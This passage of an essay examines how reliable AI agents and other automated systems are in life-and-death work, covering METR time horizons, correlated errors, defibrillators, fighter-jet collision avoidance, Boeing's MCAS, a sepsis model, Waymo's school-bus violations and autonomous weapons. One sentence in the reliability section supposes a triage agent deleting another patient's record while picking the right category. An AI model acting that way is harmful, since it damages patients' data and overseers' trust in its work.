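Ord has since changed his mind about the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. It has an extra number, k, which is 1 if the failure rate is constant and below 1 if the rate falls as the task proceeds. Hamilton found a k of about 0.6 for AI agents. An agent is therefore more likely to fail early on, and less likely to fail in the second hour if it has survived the first. The ratio of logarithms in the formula is now raised to the power 1/k, which makes the horizons at high success rates even shorter.

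| Success rate | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 1 second |

Sixteen hours is a realistic starting point, since METR estimated in spring 2026 that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least that length. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* reports that its measured 80% horizon was just over three hours, while Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts it at four hours, based on a reading of METR's chart. Both figures are between the table's two estimates. In a note on modelling choices, METR (2026) suggests that the published 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, though this is very uncertain.

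The lower rows are much less certain. Hamilton found that METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and it gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the Weibull's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull but calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". A reasonable estimate of the 99% horizon for a 16-hour agent ranges from under a minute to about a quarter of an hour.

METR also warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. To find the point where an agent fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails, and the best agents now solve most of the long ones. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of five to 66 hours.

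People also make mistakes on short tasks. Their k is about 0.37, so a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks but worse on very short ones. However, those people were contractors unfamiliar with the project, so the estimate may not apply to a nurse assessing her thousandth case of chest pain.

### Outside the benchmark

In November 2026 METR published results from a larger set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish work that takes a person about a week. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published the same month, estimated that in October agents succeeded at 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight hours,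 up from 13%. Progress was fast, but the agents still failed at more than half of the tasks in both groups.

Naam calculates from such data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for vague or impossible requests. Part of the difference arises because METR times contractors who don't know the project, and an expert who does might finish the same task up to ten times faster. Naam thinks the difference is too large for this to explain all of it.

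METR's tasks are also tidier than real work, because they are self-contained and a program can score them. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* stresses that very few of the tasks carry a penalty for mistakes, a limitation METR acknowledges. An agent that writes faulty code can run it, see the error and try again. The soldier at the checkpoint cannot try again, and a nurse can do so only until the patient leaves.

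The November update added tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task resembles triage, but both show that a long horizon in programming doesn't carry over to every task that takes a person an hour. Nobody has measured a horizon for triage, and METR (2026) says in a note on the measure's limits that horizons differ by orders of magnitude between fields.

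### Measuring reliability directly

Several researchers now argue that reliability needs its own tests. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) borrows four questions from aviation and other fields where failures kill: whether the system behaves the same way when someone repeats the task, whether it copes when conditions change slightly, whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail, and how bad the consequences are when it does. According to the paper, a more capable system is not automatically more reliable. ChatGPT Health did badly at recognising when it was likely to fail, since it was almost as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

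Repeating a task can help show whether a system fails occasionally or consistently. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of spreadsheet questions correctly on all five attempts. It could have had about a 91% chance of being right on each attempt at every question (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.625), or it could have always got 62.5% of the questions right and always failed the rest. A user who asked five times and took the most common answer would be right more than 99% of the time in the first case, but asking again would not help in the second. GPT-5 always solved some tasks and never solved others, which suggests that the truth is usually somewhere in between.

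*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that systems which act on the world must be able to recover from errors and remain under people's control. It describes the severity of agents' failures as "heavy-tailed", meaning that most do no harm but a few are catastrophic. The average severity measured in a test therefore depends mainly on whether a catastrophe happened to occur during it. The paper also recommends examining everything an agent did, not just its final answer, because a triage agent might choose the right category after deleting another patient's record.

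### When old evidence stops counting

The rule of three assumes independent trials of the same system under the same conditions. AI systems often break all three assumptions.

Test cases are less independent than they look. If a hospital's 1,000 cases are 50 patients described in 20 ways each, a system that misjudges one patient's illness will tend to get all 20 versions of that case wrong. For such errors, the hospital effectively has 50 trials, so the upper bound on the error rate is 6% instead of 0.3%. A reviewer made much the same objection to the 960 vignettes in the ChatGPT Health study.

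Errors are also correlated across copies of a model. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each see one patient a year with a rare and deadly illness. If each hospital's nurse has a 5% chance of missing it, independently of the others, about 50 patients die. If all the hospitals use one model, and there is a 5% chance that the model cannot recognise the illness, either nobody dies or all 1,000 patients do. The expected number of deaths is the same, but losing all 1,000 patients is almost impossible with independent nurses. However, a developer who discovers the model's error can correct it everywhere at once.

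Adding a second model as a check helps less than it would if the two models' errors were independent. If each model misses one emergency in 100, independent errors would mean that both miss only one in 10,000. But if the same patients are difficult for both models, both might miss one in 100. Butler and Finelli raised this problem about aircraft computers that run separately written programs. They argued that no experiment can justify assuming independence when the claimed failure rate is extremely low, because it would have to last as long as the test engineers were trying to avoid. LLMs have more in common than such programs, since their developers train them on much of the same text, and METR reports in its note that different models' results on its tasks are correlated.

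The system changes too. A developer may update a model every few weeks, and a change that improves its answers about diabetes could make those about asthma worse. A clean record of 1,000 cases is direct evidence only about the version that was tested. The hospital can repeat the test after each update, or keep the old version and accept its known faults. Driverless cars have the same problem. If 275 million miles are spread over ten versions of the software, each version has driven an average of only 27.5 million. Engineers can combine those miles only if they can show that the changes between versions didn't matter.

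Patients change even if the model stays the same. A system tested in summer may be used in a flu epidemic for the first time in January. After this kind of distribution shift, the bound from the earlier test is no longer evidence that the system is safe or that it is unsafe.

### Safer than whom?

The calculations so far show how to compare a failure rate with a limit, but people have to choose the limit. For cars, Kalra and Paddock used the average rate for all human driving, which includes drunk drivers and people looking at their phones. A car that only matched this average would be more dangerous than a sober, careful driver, and some engineers think it would be irresponsible to sell such a car. But the philosophers Sparrow and Howard have argued that once driverless cars are safer than the average human driver, the law should require them.

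Delay can also lead to deaths. In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves argue against holding cars back until they are nearly perfect. About 39,000 people a year die on American roads. If cars that were 10% safer did all the driving, they would save about 3,900 lives a year while engineers worked on better ones. The argument is strong if we know that the cars are 10% safer. But by the same approximation as before, showing that would take about 22 billion miles, some 80 times what Waymo had driven. The argument for early release is therefore weakest when the estimated improvement is small, because an error in the estimate could mean that the cars increase deaths.

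Requiring a machine to match the best human would be more cautious but hard to apply. The best nurse for chest pain may not be the best for sick children, and few patients would have seen her anyway. Hospitals don't demand statistical proof of safety from people either. A new surgeon who has done 50 operations without a death could, by the rule of three, have a death rate of up to 6%. Hospitals trust her because she trained like thousands of surgeons whose results they know, and they have no comparable knowledge about a new AI system.

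For most patients, the fairest comparison is with whoever would otherwise make the decision. A passer-by cannot read a heart rhythm, so a defibrillator only has to be better than waiting for the ambulance. A chatbot that misses one emergency in ten might help somebody a day's journey from a clinic but harm somebody who would otherwise have phoned a nurse. The Oxford experiment made this comparison for the British public, and the chatbots did no better than the alternative.

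That baseline can shift once a system is in use. If a hospital buys a triage system and then stops employing a night nurse, the alternative to the system becomes no triage at night, and almost any system will look good by comparison. The hospital should compare the system with the nurse it used to employ.

An average can also hide higher error rates in some groups of patients. A system that halved deaths overall might still miss more heart attacks in women than the nurses did. To check, the hospital has to count women's emergencies separately. If 25 of the 50 emergencies in its test are women's and the system catches them all, the upper bound on its miss rate for women is still about 11%.

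## Where do machines already make life-and-death decisions alone?

Some machines already make life-and-death decisions that nobody checks first. Defibrillators give shocks, software takes the controls of a fighter jet from its pilot, and guns on some warships fire automatically at incoming missiles. The defibrillators and the jet's software have only a small part of human intelligence, and they can save lives with it largely because of the tasks people give them.

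### From a heartbeat to a shock

An automated external defibrillator (AED), like those on station walls, in practice decides whether to give a shock, even if a passer-by has to press the button.

An automated external defibrillator (AED) first needs a clean signal. In *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing*, Didon, Jekova and colleagues (2024) studied a French AED that measures the voltage between its pads 500 times a second. If nobody is pressing on the patient's chest, it needs five seconds of signal, or 2,500 measurements.

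The software then reduces the measurements to a few features, such as the height, rate and shape of the waves. Each heartbeat produces a tall, narrow spike on the trace. In ventricular fibrillation, the heart muscle quivers without pumping blood, and the trace becomes an irregular wave without clear spikes. A shock can stop fibrillation, but it cannot restart a heart whose trace is almost flat.

*Reliability of old and new ventricular fibrillation detection algorithms* compares mathematical methods of telling these rhythms apart. One of the oldest measures how closely the trace resembles a simple wave:

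leakage = Σ|V(t) + V(t − T/2)| ÷ Σ(|V(t)| + |V(t − T/2)|)

V(t) is the voltage at time t, and T is the average length of one wave. In a smooth wave, the voltage half a wave earlier is equal and opposite. For example, 5 and −5 add up to 0, so the leakage is close to 0. A spike of 10 with a flat line half a wave earlier gives a leakage of 10 ÷ 10, or 1. Low leakage therefore suggests fibrillation.

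Finally, the software uses the features to advise for or against a shock. Its sensitivity is the share of shockable rhythms for which it advises a shock, and its specificity is the share of other rhythms for which it does not advise one. The American Heart Association sets minimum values for each rhythm. The table compares these minimums with the results from 285 patients the Paris Fire Brigade treated.

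| Heart rhythm | Right advice | Required accuracy | Result in Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | Shock | Over 90% | 94.9% (657 of 692) |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | Over 99% | 100% (16 of 16) |
| Other organised rhythms | No shock | Over 95% | 99.3% (1,077 of 1,085) |
| Almost flat trace | No shock | Over 95% | 99.7% (617 of 619) |

For rapid ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, the required sensitivity is only 75%, according to *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal*.

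The standards are strictest about normal rhythms because a needless shock can send a healthy heart into fibrillation and kill someone who had only fainted. Missing a fibrillation is also dangerous, but the device checks again after about two minutes of chest compressions, so a miss often only delays the shock. If the signal was too weak to recognise, though, it may still be too weak at the next check.

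Employees of the manufacturer co-wrote the Paris study, and its results have two other weaknesses. Sixteen traces of normal rhythm are far too few to demonstrate 99% specificity. The study also included only patients for whom the device had advised a shock at its first analysis, so it could not count fibrillations the device missed at that point.

The study also shows how engineers can widen a machine's operating limits. Chest compressions distort the signal, so older devices can analyse it only after the rescuer stops. The French model makes a provisional analysis during compressions and signals for a pause only if it detects a shockable rhythm. It then checks the clean signal for five seconds. During compressions, it wrongly flagged 117 of 1,465 traces that did not need a shock, but after the second check it advised a shock for only three of them. Most of the mistakes therefore led only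 to a pause in compressions of about ten seconds.

The limits are less clear for children. *Automated external defibrillator*, a study of cardiac arrests in children, judged the devices by the general standards because there are none specific to children.

### A defibrillator under the skin

An implanted defibrillator works without help from a passer-by. It sits under the skin of the chest, usually with a wire running into the heart, and measures the time between beats. If the heart rate stays above a limit set by a doctor for long enough, the device tries to restore a normal rhythm with rapid small pulses or a shock.

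In 2002 Arthur Moss and his colleagues reported a randomised trial in 1,232 people whose hearts pumped weakly after a heart attack. Over an average of 20 months, 14.2% of those with an implanted defibrillator died, compared with 19.8% of those without one, a difference of about one death for every 18 implants.

The implants also gave about 11.5% of patients at least one shock they did not need, often because the device misclassified a fast but less dangerous rhythm as a deadly one. These shocks are painful, and patients are usually conscious when they receive them.

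In 2012 Moss and his colleagues reported a comparison of implanted defibrillators set to begin treatment at 170 beats a minute, as was then usual, with others set to wait for 200. At the higher setting, 4% of patients received needless treatment, compared with 20% at the lower one, and 3.2% died, compared with 6.6%. Only 50 people died in the two groups together, so the size of the difference in deaths is uncertain. Still, the devices did better because people had counted their errors and raised the threshold, not because the devices had become more intelligent.

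Doctors also have to choose the right patients. A Danish trial in 2016 tested implants in people whose hearts were weak for reasons other than blocked arteries. Of the patients with an implant, 21.6% died from any cause, compared with 23.4% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even an implant that treats every dangerous rhythm correctly may do little for patients who mostly die of something else.

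### Pulling up a fighter jet

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Weber, writing for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, reports that such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of deaths among F-16 pilots.

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) can take over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It uses a digital terrain map to calculate the aircraft's position relative to the ground, according to Asia Times. It also predicts the path the aircraft would take if the system levelled the wings and pulled up hard. It waits until that manoeuvre would only just clear the ground, then performs it. The pilot doesn't have to do anything but can override the system, according to Defence Blog.

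The system waits so long because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. Unwanted climbs could expose them to enemy fire, and pilots who experienced many would switch the system off. Its designers therefore gave first priority to doing no harm, second to staying out of the pilot's way and third to preventing collisions.

Air Combat Command reports that Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic climbs during testing without a failure. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Some of those pilots might have survived without it, but it acts so late that few would have had time to recover.

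### Why so little intelligence is enough

Defibrillators and Auto GCAS have very different jobs, but their tasks have several things in common:

- The inputs that matter are few, and instruments can measure them.
- People have agreed on the aim beforehand.
- Errors come to light, so somebody can count them.
- The system stays within its operating limits.
- The system has a safe fallback, or waiting is more dangerous than acting.

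When all five conditions hold, people have done most of the work that needs general competence by the time they switch the machine on. They have chosen what to measure, what to aim for and which kind of error is worse, so the machine only has to be accurate and fast.

The need for an agreed aim is easy to overlook because hardly anyone objects to restarting a heart. But an implanted defibrillator keeps shocking a patient who is dying of cancer unless somebody turns it off. Even if it reads the heart's rhythm correctly, it can't detect that the patient no longer wants their heart restarted.

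The fallback in a doubtful case depends on the machine. An AED can withhold the shock and wait, because the passer-by can continue chest compressions. Auto GCAS cannot safely wait once the aircraft is about to hit the ground, but almost any climb is then better than none. A triage system is in a harder position, because it can pass doubtful patients to a nurse only if one is free.

### Boeing's single sensor

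The Boeing 737 MAX had software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), whose task was almost as narrow as a defibrillator's. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. MCAS compensated by adjusting the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle.

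On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Its left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS pushed the nose down although the aircraft was flying normally. The pilots raised the nose more than 20 times, but MCAS kept lowering it. On 10 March 2019, a faulty reading led to a similar crash in Ethiopia that killed 157 people.

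The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Engineers had specified one important input and an aim that nobody objected to, but the sensor could give a wrong reading, and MCAS had no check to detect this and no safe fallback. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and assumed that pilots would quickly recognise a fault and switch off the motor that moved the tail.

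People can learn from an error only if they know which system caused it. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flying the same aircraft had the same problem and switched off the motor. But they did not know about MCAS, and neither they nor the mechanics identified the cause, so the aircraft flew again the next morning.

Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and turns MCAS off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS also acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and the pilots can always overpower it. These changes did not require more intelligence. The aircraft can fly without MCAS, so doing nothing had always been a safe response to a doubtful reading.

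### A sepsis alarm away from home

The Epic Sepsis Model is a less deadly example, partly because it only alerted hospital staff. Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record systems, built it to predict which patients would develop sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals used it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

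In comparisons between a patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, Epic's sepsis prediction model gave the first a higher score only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic had reported figures of 76% to 83%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

At a commonly used threshold, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but the patient had sepsis in only 843 of them, or about one in eight. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. A nurse who answered every alert would usually find no sepsis, and would have reason to start ignoring the alerts.

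Part of the discrepancy came from disagreement about what the model should predict, although everyone wanted to prevent deaths from sepsis. Epic had trained the model to predict sepsis as defined by hospital billing codes. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that this definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

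The model also used information that reflected what doctors already suspected. In 2024 Fahad Kamran and colleagues at Michigan found that it distinguished patients with the condition from those without it well when they included predictions from the whole hospital stay, but did little better than guessing before a doctor had ordered a blood test for infection. This made it of little use to patients whose illness nobody had noticed.

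According to IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, which were often the hospitals that most needed help.

Epic released a new version in 2022 with a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. These changes address much of the criticism, but each hospital then has its own version and cannot rely on another hospital's results. Other systems seem to transfer better. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested Duke University's Sepsis Watch in the emergency departments of another health system. Sepsis Watch ranked patients with sepsis above those without it more than 90% of the time at each of the four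 sites. That is good evidence of accuracy, but the study did not test whether fewer patients died.

### A taxi without a driver

Driverless taxis are a much harder case. The company decides which streets they use, what weather they drive in and how fast they go. But nobody can list in advance everything that might appear on those streets, and driving safely often depends on what other people intend to do.

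Waymo drove its 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Two other sets of results cover fewer miles but give more independent evidence. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, though Waymo's researchers led the study. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) comes from IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers.

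| Results | Driverless miles | Who made the comparison | Fewer crashes than human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Waymo's researchers, with peer review | 85% fewer with serious injuries or deaths |
| IIHS | About 50 million | Insurers' institute | 68% fewer of the kind people report to police; 81% fewer with injuries |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Company, using its published method | 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths; 82% fewer with any injury |

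IIHS and Waymo reached almost the same figure for injuries, so Waymo probably didn't invent its advantage by choosing a convenient method. All three comparisons still rely on Waymo's mileage figures. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for other companies because they do not publish their mileage.

Automatic emergency braking cannot explain most of the difference in crashes between Waymo's cars and human drivers. At junctions, Waymo's cars were in 15 crashes with injuries, when human drivers would have had about 404 over the same distance. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) think the figures mainly show that automatic braking works, and object that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with ordinary traffic, including old cars and distracted drivers. But a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found 90%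 fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for recent human-driven cars.

Another objection is that an empty car has nobody inside to injure. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's California miles carry no passenger. Waymo answers that crashes in which an airbag goes off have also fallen by 82%, and its airbags work whether or not anyone is in the car.

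Neither answer shows how often the cars kill people. Waymo says its cars have not yet driven far enough to compare deaths alone. The comparison also leaves out motorways, and none of the five cities gets much snow. The evidence is strong that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than the average driver on the streets where they operate, but it is much weaker for deaths and for other roads.

### Stopped school buses

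American drivers must usually stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, since children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin began stopping for these buses and then driving on too soon.

Waymo explained in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, that it had programmed its cars not to block priority vehicles, including school buses. That August, it changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, when a car was waiting for a bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off.

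Both rules were sensible, but the software prioritized the wrong one. A human driver knows why the bus has stopped and would see no reason to get out of its way. Designers can easily leave out this kind of social knowledge. The old rule had caused no such trouble before the update, so Waymo's earlier record was no guarantee against it.

Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. By late January, Austin's schools had recorded 23, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), and Atlanta's had recorded nine. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the regulator opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether the correction had worked. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the correction was in place.

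Waymo's cars can send questions to remote staff, who provide information but do not normally steer. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a staff member in Michigan, who wrongly answered "No". It then drove past the bus while the bus's stop signs were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

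CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports a claim by Waymo's chief safety officer that the cars encounter thousands of school buses a week and handle them better than people do. He pointed out that human drivers in Austin had illegally passed school buses more than 10,000 times a year. That total doesn't prove his claim, because there are far more human drivers. A fair comparison would need the number of violations per thousand buses encountered, for both Waymo and human drivers. No collisions had occurred, but this is also weak evidence when collisions are rare.

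Schools asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children, and Waymo refused. Koopman asks in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* what it would take for a company to suspend its service when it has proof that its cars are breaking the law. If the company alone decides this, it also decides how much risk other people's children should bear, and it has a financial reason to keep operating.

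### When stopping is not safe

A driverless car that meets something it cannot handle can usually stop. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's software treats a junction with dead traffic lights as one where drivers stop and take turns. But the cars also sent so many confirmation requests at once that remote staff fell behind. Cars waited in the road and added to the congestion until Waymo suspended the service.

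Waymo said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights that day, so the software could handle such junctions itself. The fallback failed because engineers had designed it for one stuck car at a time. Dozens of stopped cars are more than a nuisance because they can hold up an ambulance.

Waymo's cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA reports that the company placed tighter limits on driving in bad weather and updated the cars' maps while its engineers worked on a permanent fix. In May 2026, Waymo also paused its motorway service because of difficulties around construction sites, the Arizona Daily Star's *Data* reports.

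### Competence or a well-drawn boundary?

These episodes show that Waymo's safety depends partly on people who notice where the cars do badly and keep them from driving there. An experienced driver from Phoenix can usually tell when the water on a road is too deep to drive through, even if she has never seen a flooded road. The cars could not do this reliably, so the company made the judgement for them.

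But careful limits can explain only part of Waymo's record. The comparisons use human drivers in the same areas, so Waymo gains little by choosing easy streets. Its cars deal every day with cyclists, impatient drivers and people stepping out from behind vans, in combinations that no engineer listed. In Atlanta, where Waymo had driven only 8.6 million miles by June 2026, it reports 87% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. This suggests that much of the cars' skill carries over to a new city, although the company prepares for each city before letting the cars drive there alone.

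So the cars work within a well-defined boundary and are broadly competent inside it, at least at avoiding collisions. They may be worse at anticipating danger. On 23 January 2026 a child ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the car braked from 17 miles an hour to under six before it hit her, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. That may be true of someone who was also driving at 17, but a driver who saw the children, the crossing guard and the parked cars might already have slowed down.

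Waymo's record also shows that a machine can do a task well without meeting every condition that defibrillators meet. Its cars have to handle many inputs, but the company makes up for this with an enormous amount of driving experience, in which crashes are hard to overlook, and with cars that can usually stop safely. A hospital would struggle to do the same for triage, where mistakes often stay hidden. The soldier at the checkpoint has no similarly safe option, because holding fire may also lead to deaths.

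A winter with heavy snow would be a good test of how well Waymo's cars drive beyond their present limits. The company could publish their crash rate for the first few million miles, before its engineers had fixed the faults found in those miles, and compare it with the rate for local drivers on the same days. It would also have to report how often it took the cars off the road, because a low crash rate would prove little if they drove only on ploughed roads.

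## Can the decision to kill in war be made a bounded task?

Waymo chooses the streets its cars use, but an army has less control over where and how its weapons work, because the enemy tries to create conditions that nobody prepared for. Even so, some weapons choose their own targets. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as those that, once a person has activated them, can select and attack a target without anyone approving the strike. That person may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. Such a weapon has a bounded task only if people can settle the hard parts of the decision before they switch it on.

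### What an attacker has to decide

The law of armed conflict has three main rules for attackers, written down in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts much of it as customary law.

Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and an attacker in doubt about a person's status must treat them as a civilian. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects. Precaution requires the attacker to check the target, choose a weapon and a moment that spare civilians, warn them if possible, and call off the attack if it turns out to break the other rules.

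| Rule | What instruments can measure | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Shape, heat, speed, radio signals, a rifle | Whether a person is taking part in the fighting or has given up |
| Proportionality | Blast radius, number of people nearby, chance of a miss | How much the target matters, and how many civilian deaths that could justify |
| Precaution | Time left, quality of the view, other weapons within reach | How much more checking is feasible, and how much risk one's own troops should bear |

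Distinction is easiest to apply to military equipment. A tank is a lawful target whatever its crew is thinking, and a neural network can learn to recognise tanks. People, including the driver at the checkpoint, are harder to classify. A farmer may carry a rifle to protect his goats, and a man in jeans may be directing mortar fire by phone.

Proportionality requires weighing civilian deaths against military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Suppose a strike on a bridge has a 10% chance of killing 20 people in a nearby bus. Software can calculate that the expected number of civilian deaths is two, but not how much destroying the bridge is worth. It may be worth a great deal if an enemy column will cross tonight, and almost nothing if its commander changed the plan an hour ago. American planners of the 2003 invasion of Iraq needed the defence secretary's approval for strikes that they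 expected to kill about 30 civilians or more. That threshold determined who had to approve a strike, but not whether the expected deaths would be excessive.

### A man with his hands up

A man climbs out of a trench while an armed drone hovers above him. The law protects him if he clearly expresses an intention to surrender, stops fighting and doesn't try to escape. The attacker has to respond to the man's actions, not his thoughts, which makes the machine's job easier. A designer could program the drone to hold fire when both of a man's hands are empty and above his shoulders.

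But a man with a broken arm can raise only one hand. Another may hold his rifle over his head to surrender it. A third may be dragging a wounded friend with both hands while somebody behind him keeps shooting. The designer could add a rule for each of these cases, or make the drone hold fire whenever it is unsure. Enemy soldiers might then cross open ground with their hands up and pick up rifles on the other side. Pretending to surrender in order to attack is illegal, but a fixed rule would let them do it repeatedly.

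A soldier can shout at a man to kneel and watch what he does. People can also recognise surrender through a drone's camera. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers waved white cloths at an American drone that was spotting targets for a battleship, and the sailors watching its video understood that they were surrendering. An autonomous drone would have to recognise the gesture itself and determine how to respond to men it could not take prisoner.

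People also make mistakes about surrender. In 2007 an American helicopter crew in Iraq radioed that two men wanted to surrender. A military lawyer answered that nobody could surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed the men, according to US military logs that WikiLeaks published in 2010. The crew had recognised the surrender but acted on doubtful legal advice. A machine with a better rule might have spared the men, if it could also have recognised the surrender.

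### Guns that defend ships

A missile that skims the sea at 300 metres a second covers the last 1.5 kilometres to a ship in five seconds, too little time for a sailor to aim a gun. Many warships therefore carry the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that fires up to 75 rounds a second. Its radar searches for objects, and a computer checks whether an object's speed and path mean it could hit the ship. If so, and if the crew has switched on the automatic mode, the gun fires without human approval. It tracks both its bullets and the target, and corrects its aim to close the gap between them. In January 2024 the destroyer USS *Gravely* used its Phalanx to shoot down a missile that had come within about a mile of the ship.

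Shooting down incoming missiles with a ship's automatic gun meets most of the conditions that make a defibrillator's job manageable. Few things other than missiles approach a ship so low and fast, and waiting is usually worse than firing. A missile has no passengers and cannot surrender, so the decision to fire hardly ever depends on judging intent.

The gun's line of fire also has to be clear of friendly ships and aircraft. In 1991 the Phalanx on the USS *Jarrett* fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship *Missouri* had released as a decoy, and several rounds hit the *Missouri*. During an exercise in 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft instead of the target it was towing. Both crew members survived. In each case the gun tracked something that met its criteria for a threat, and people had let friendly forces into its line of fire.

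A city makes only some targets much harder to recognise. American forces in Baghdad used a land version of the Phalanx against rockets and mortar shells, with rounds that self-destruct in the air so that they don't fall on homes. Recognising a mortar shell over a city is still a bounded task, but recognising who in the street fired it is not, because the attackers may have hidden the tube and started walking home with everybody else.

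Even a small error rate per person can make a mistake likely in a crowd. Stadelmann's *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* gives the example of a factory model that judges 95% of images correctly but must inspect 30 images per product. The chance of at least one error per product is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%. A weapon that judged 95% of people correctly would have the same chance of misjudging at least one person in a street of 30, if its errors were independent. Models can also be confidently wrong about unfamiliar cases, and an enemy has a strong incentive to create such cases.

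### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American system that fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and incoming missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it destroyed several Iraqi ballistic missiles. It also shot down two allied aircraft, killing all three men aboard.

On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The British board of inquiry found that the criteria for this classification were too broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world when they could have been tailored to the few that Iraq might have. The battery sent a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so its crew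 couldn't see what was happening elsewhere in the air war. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired.

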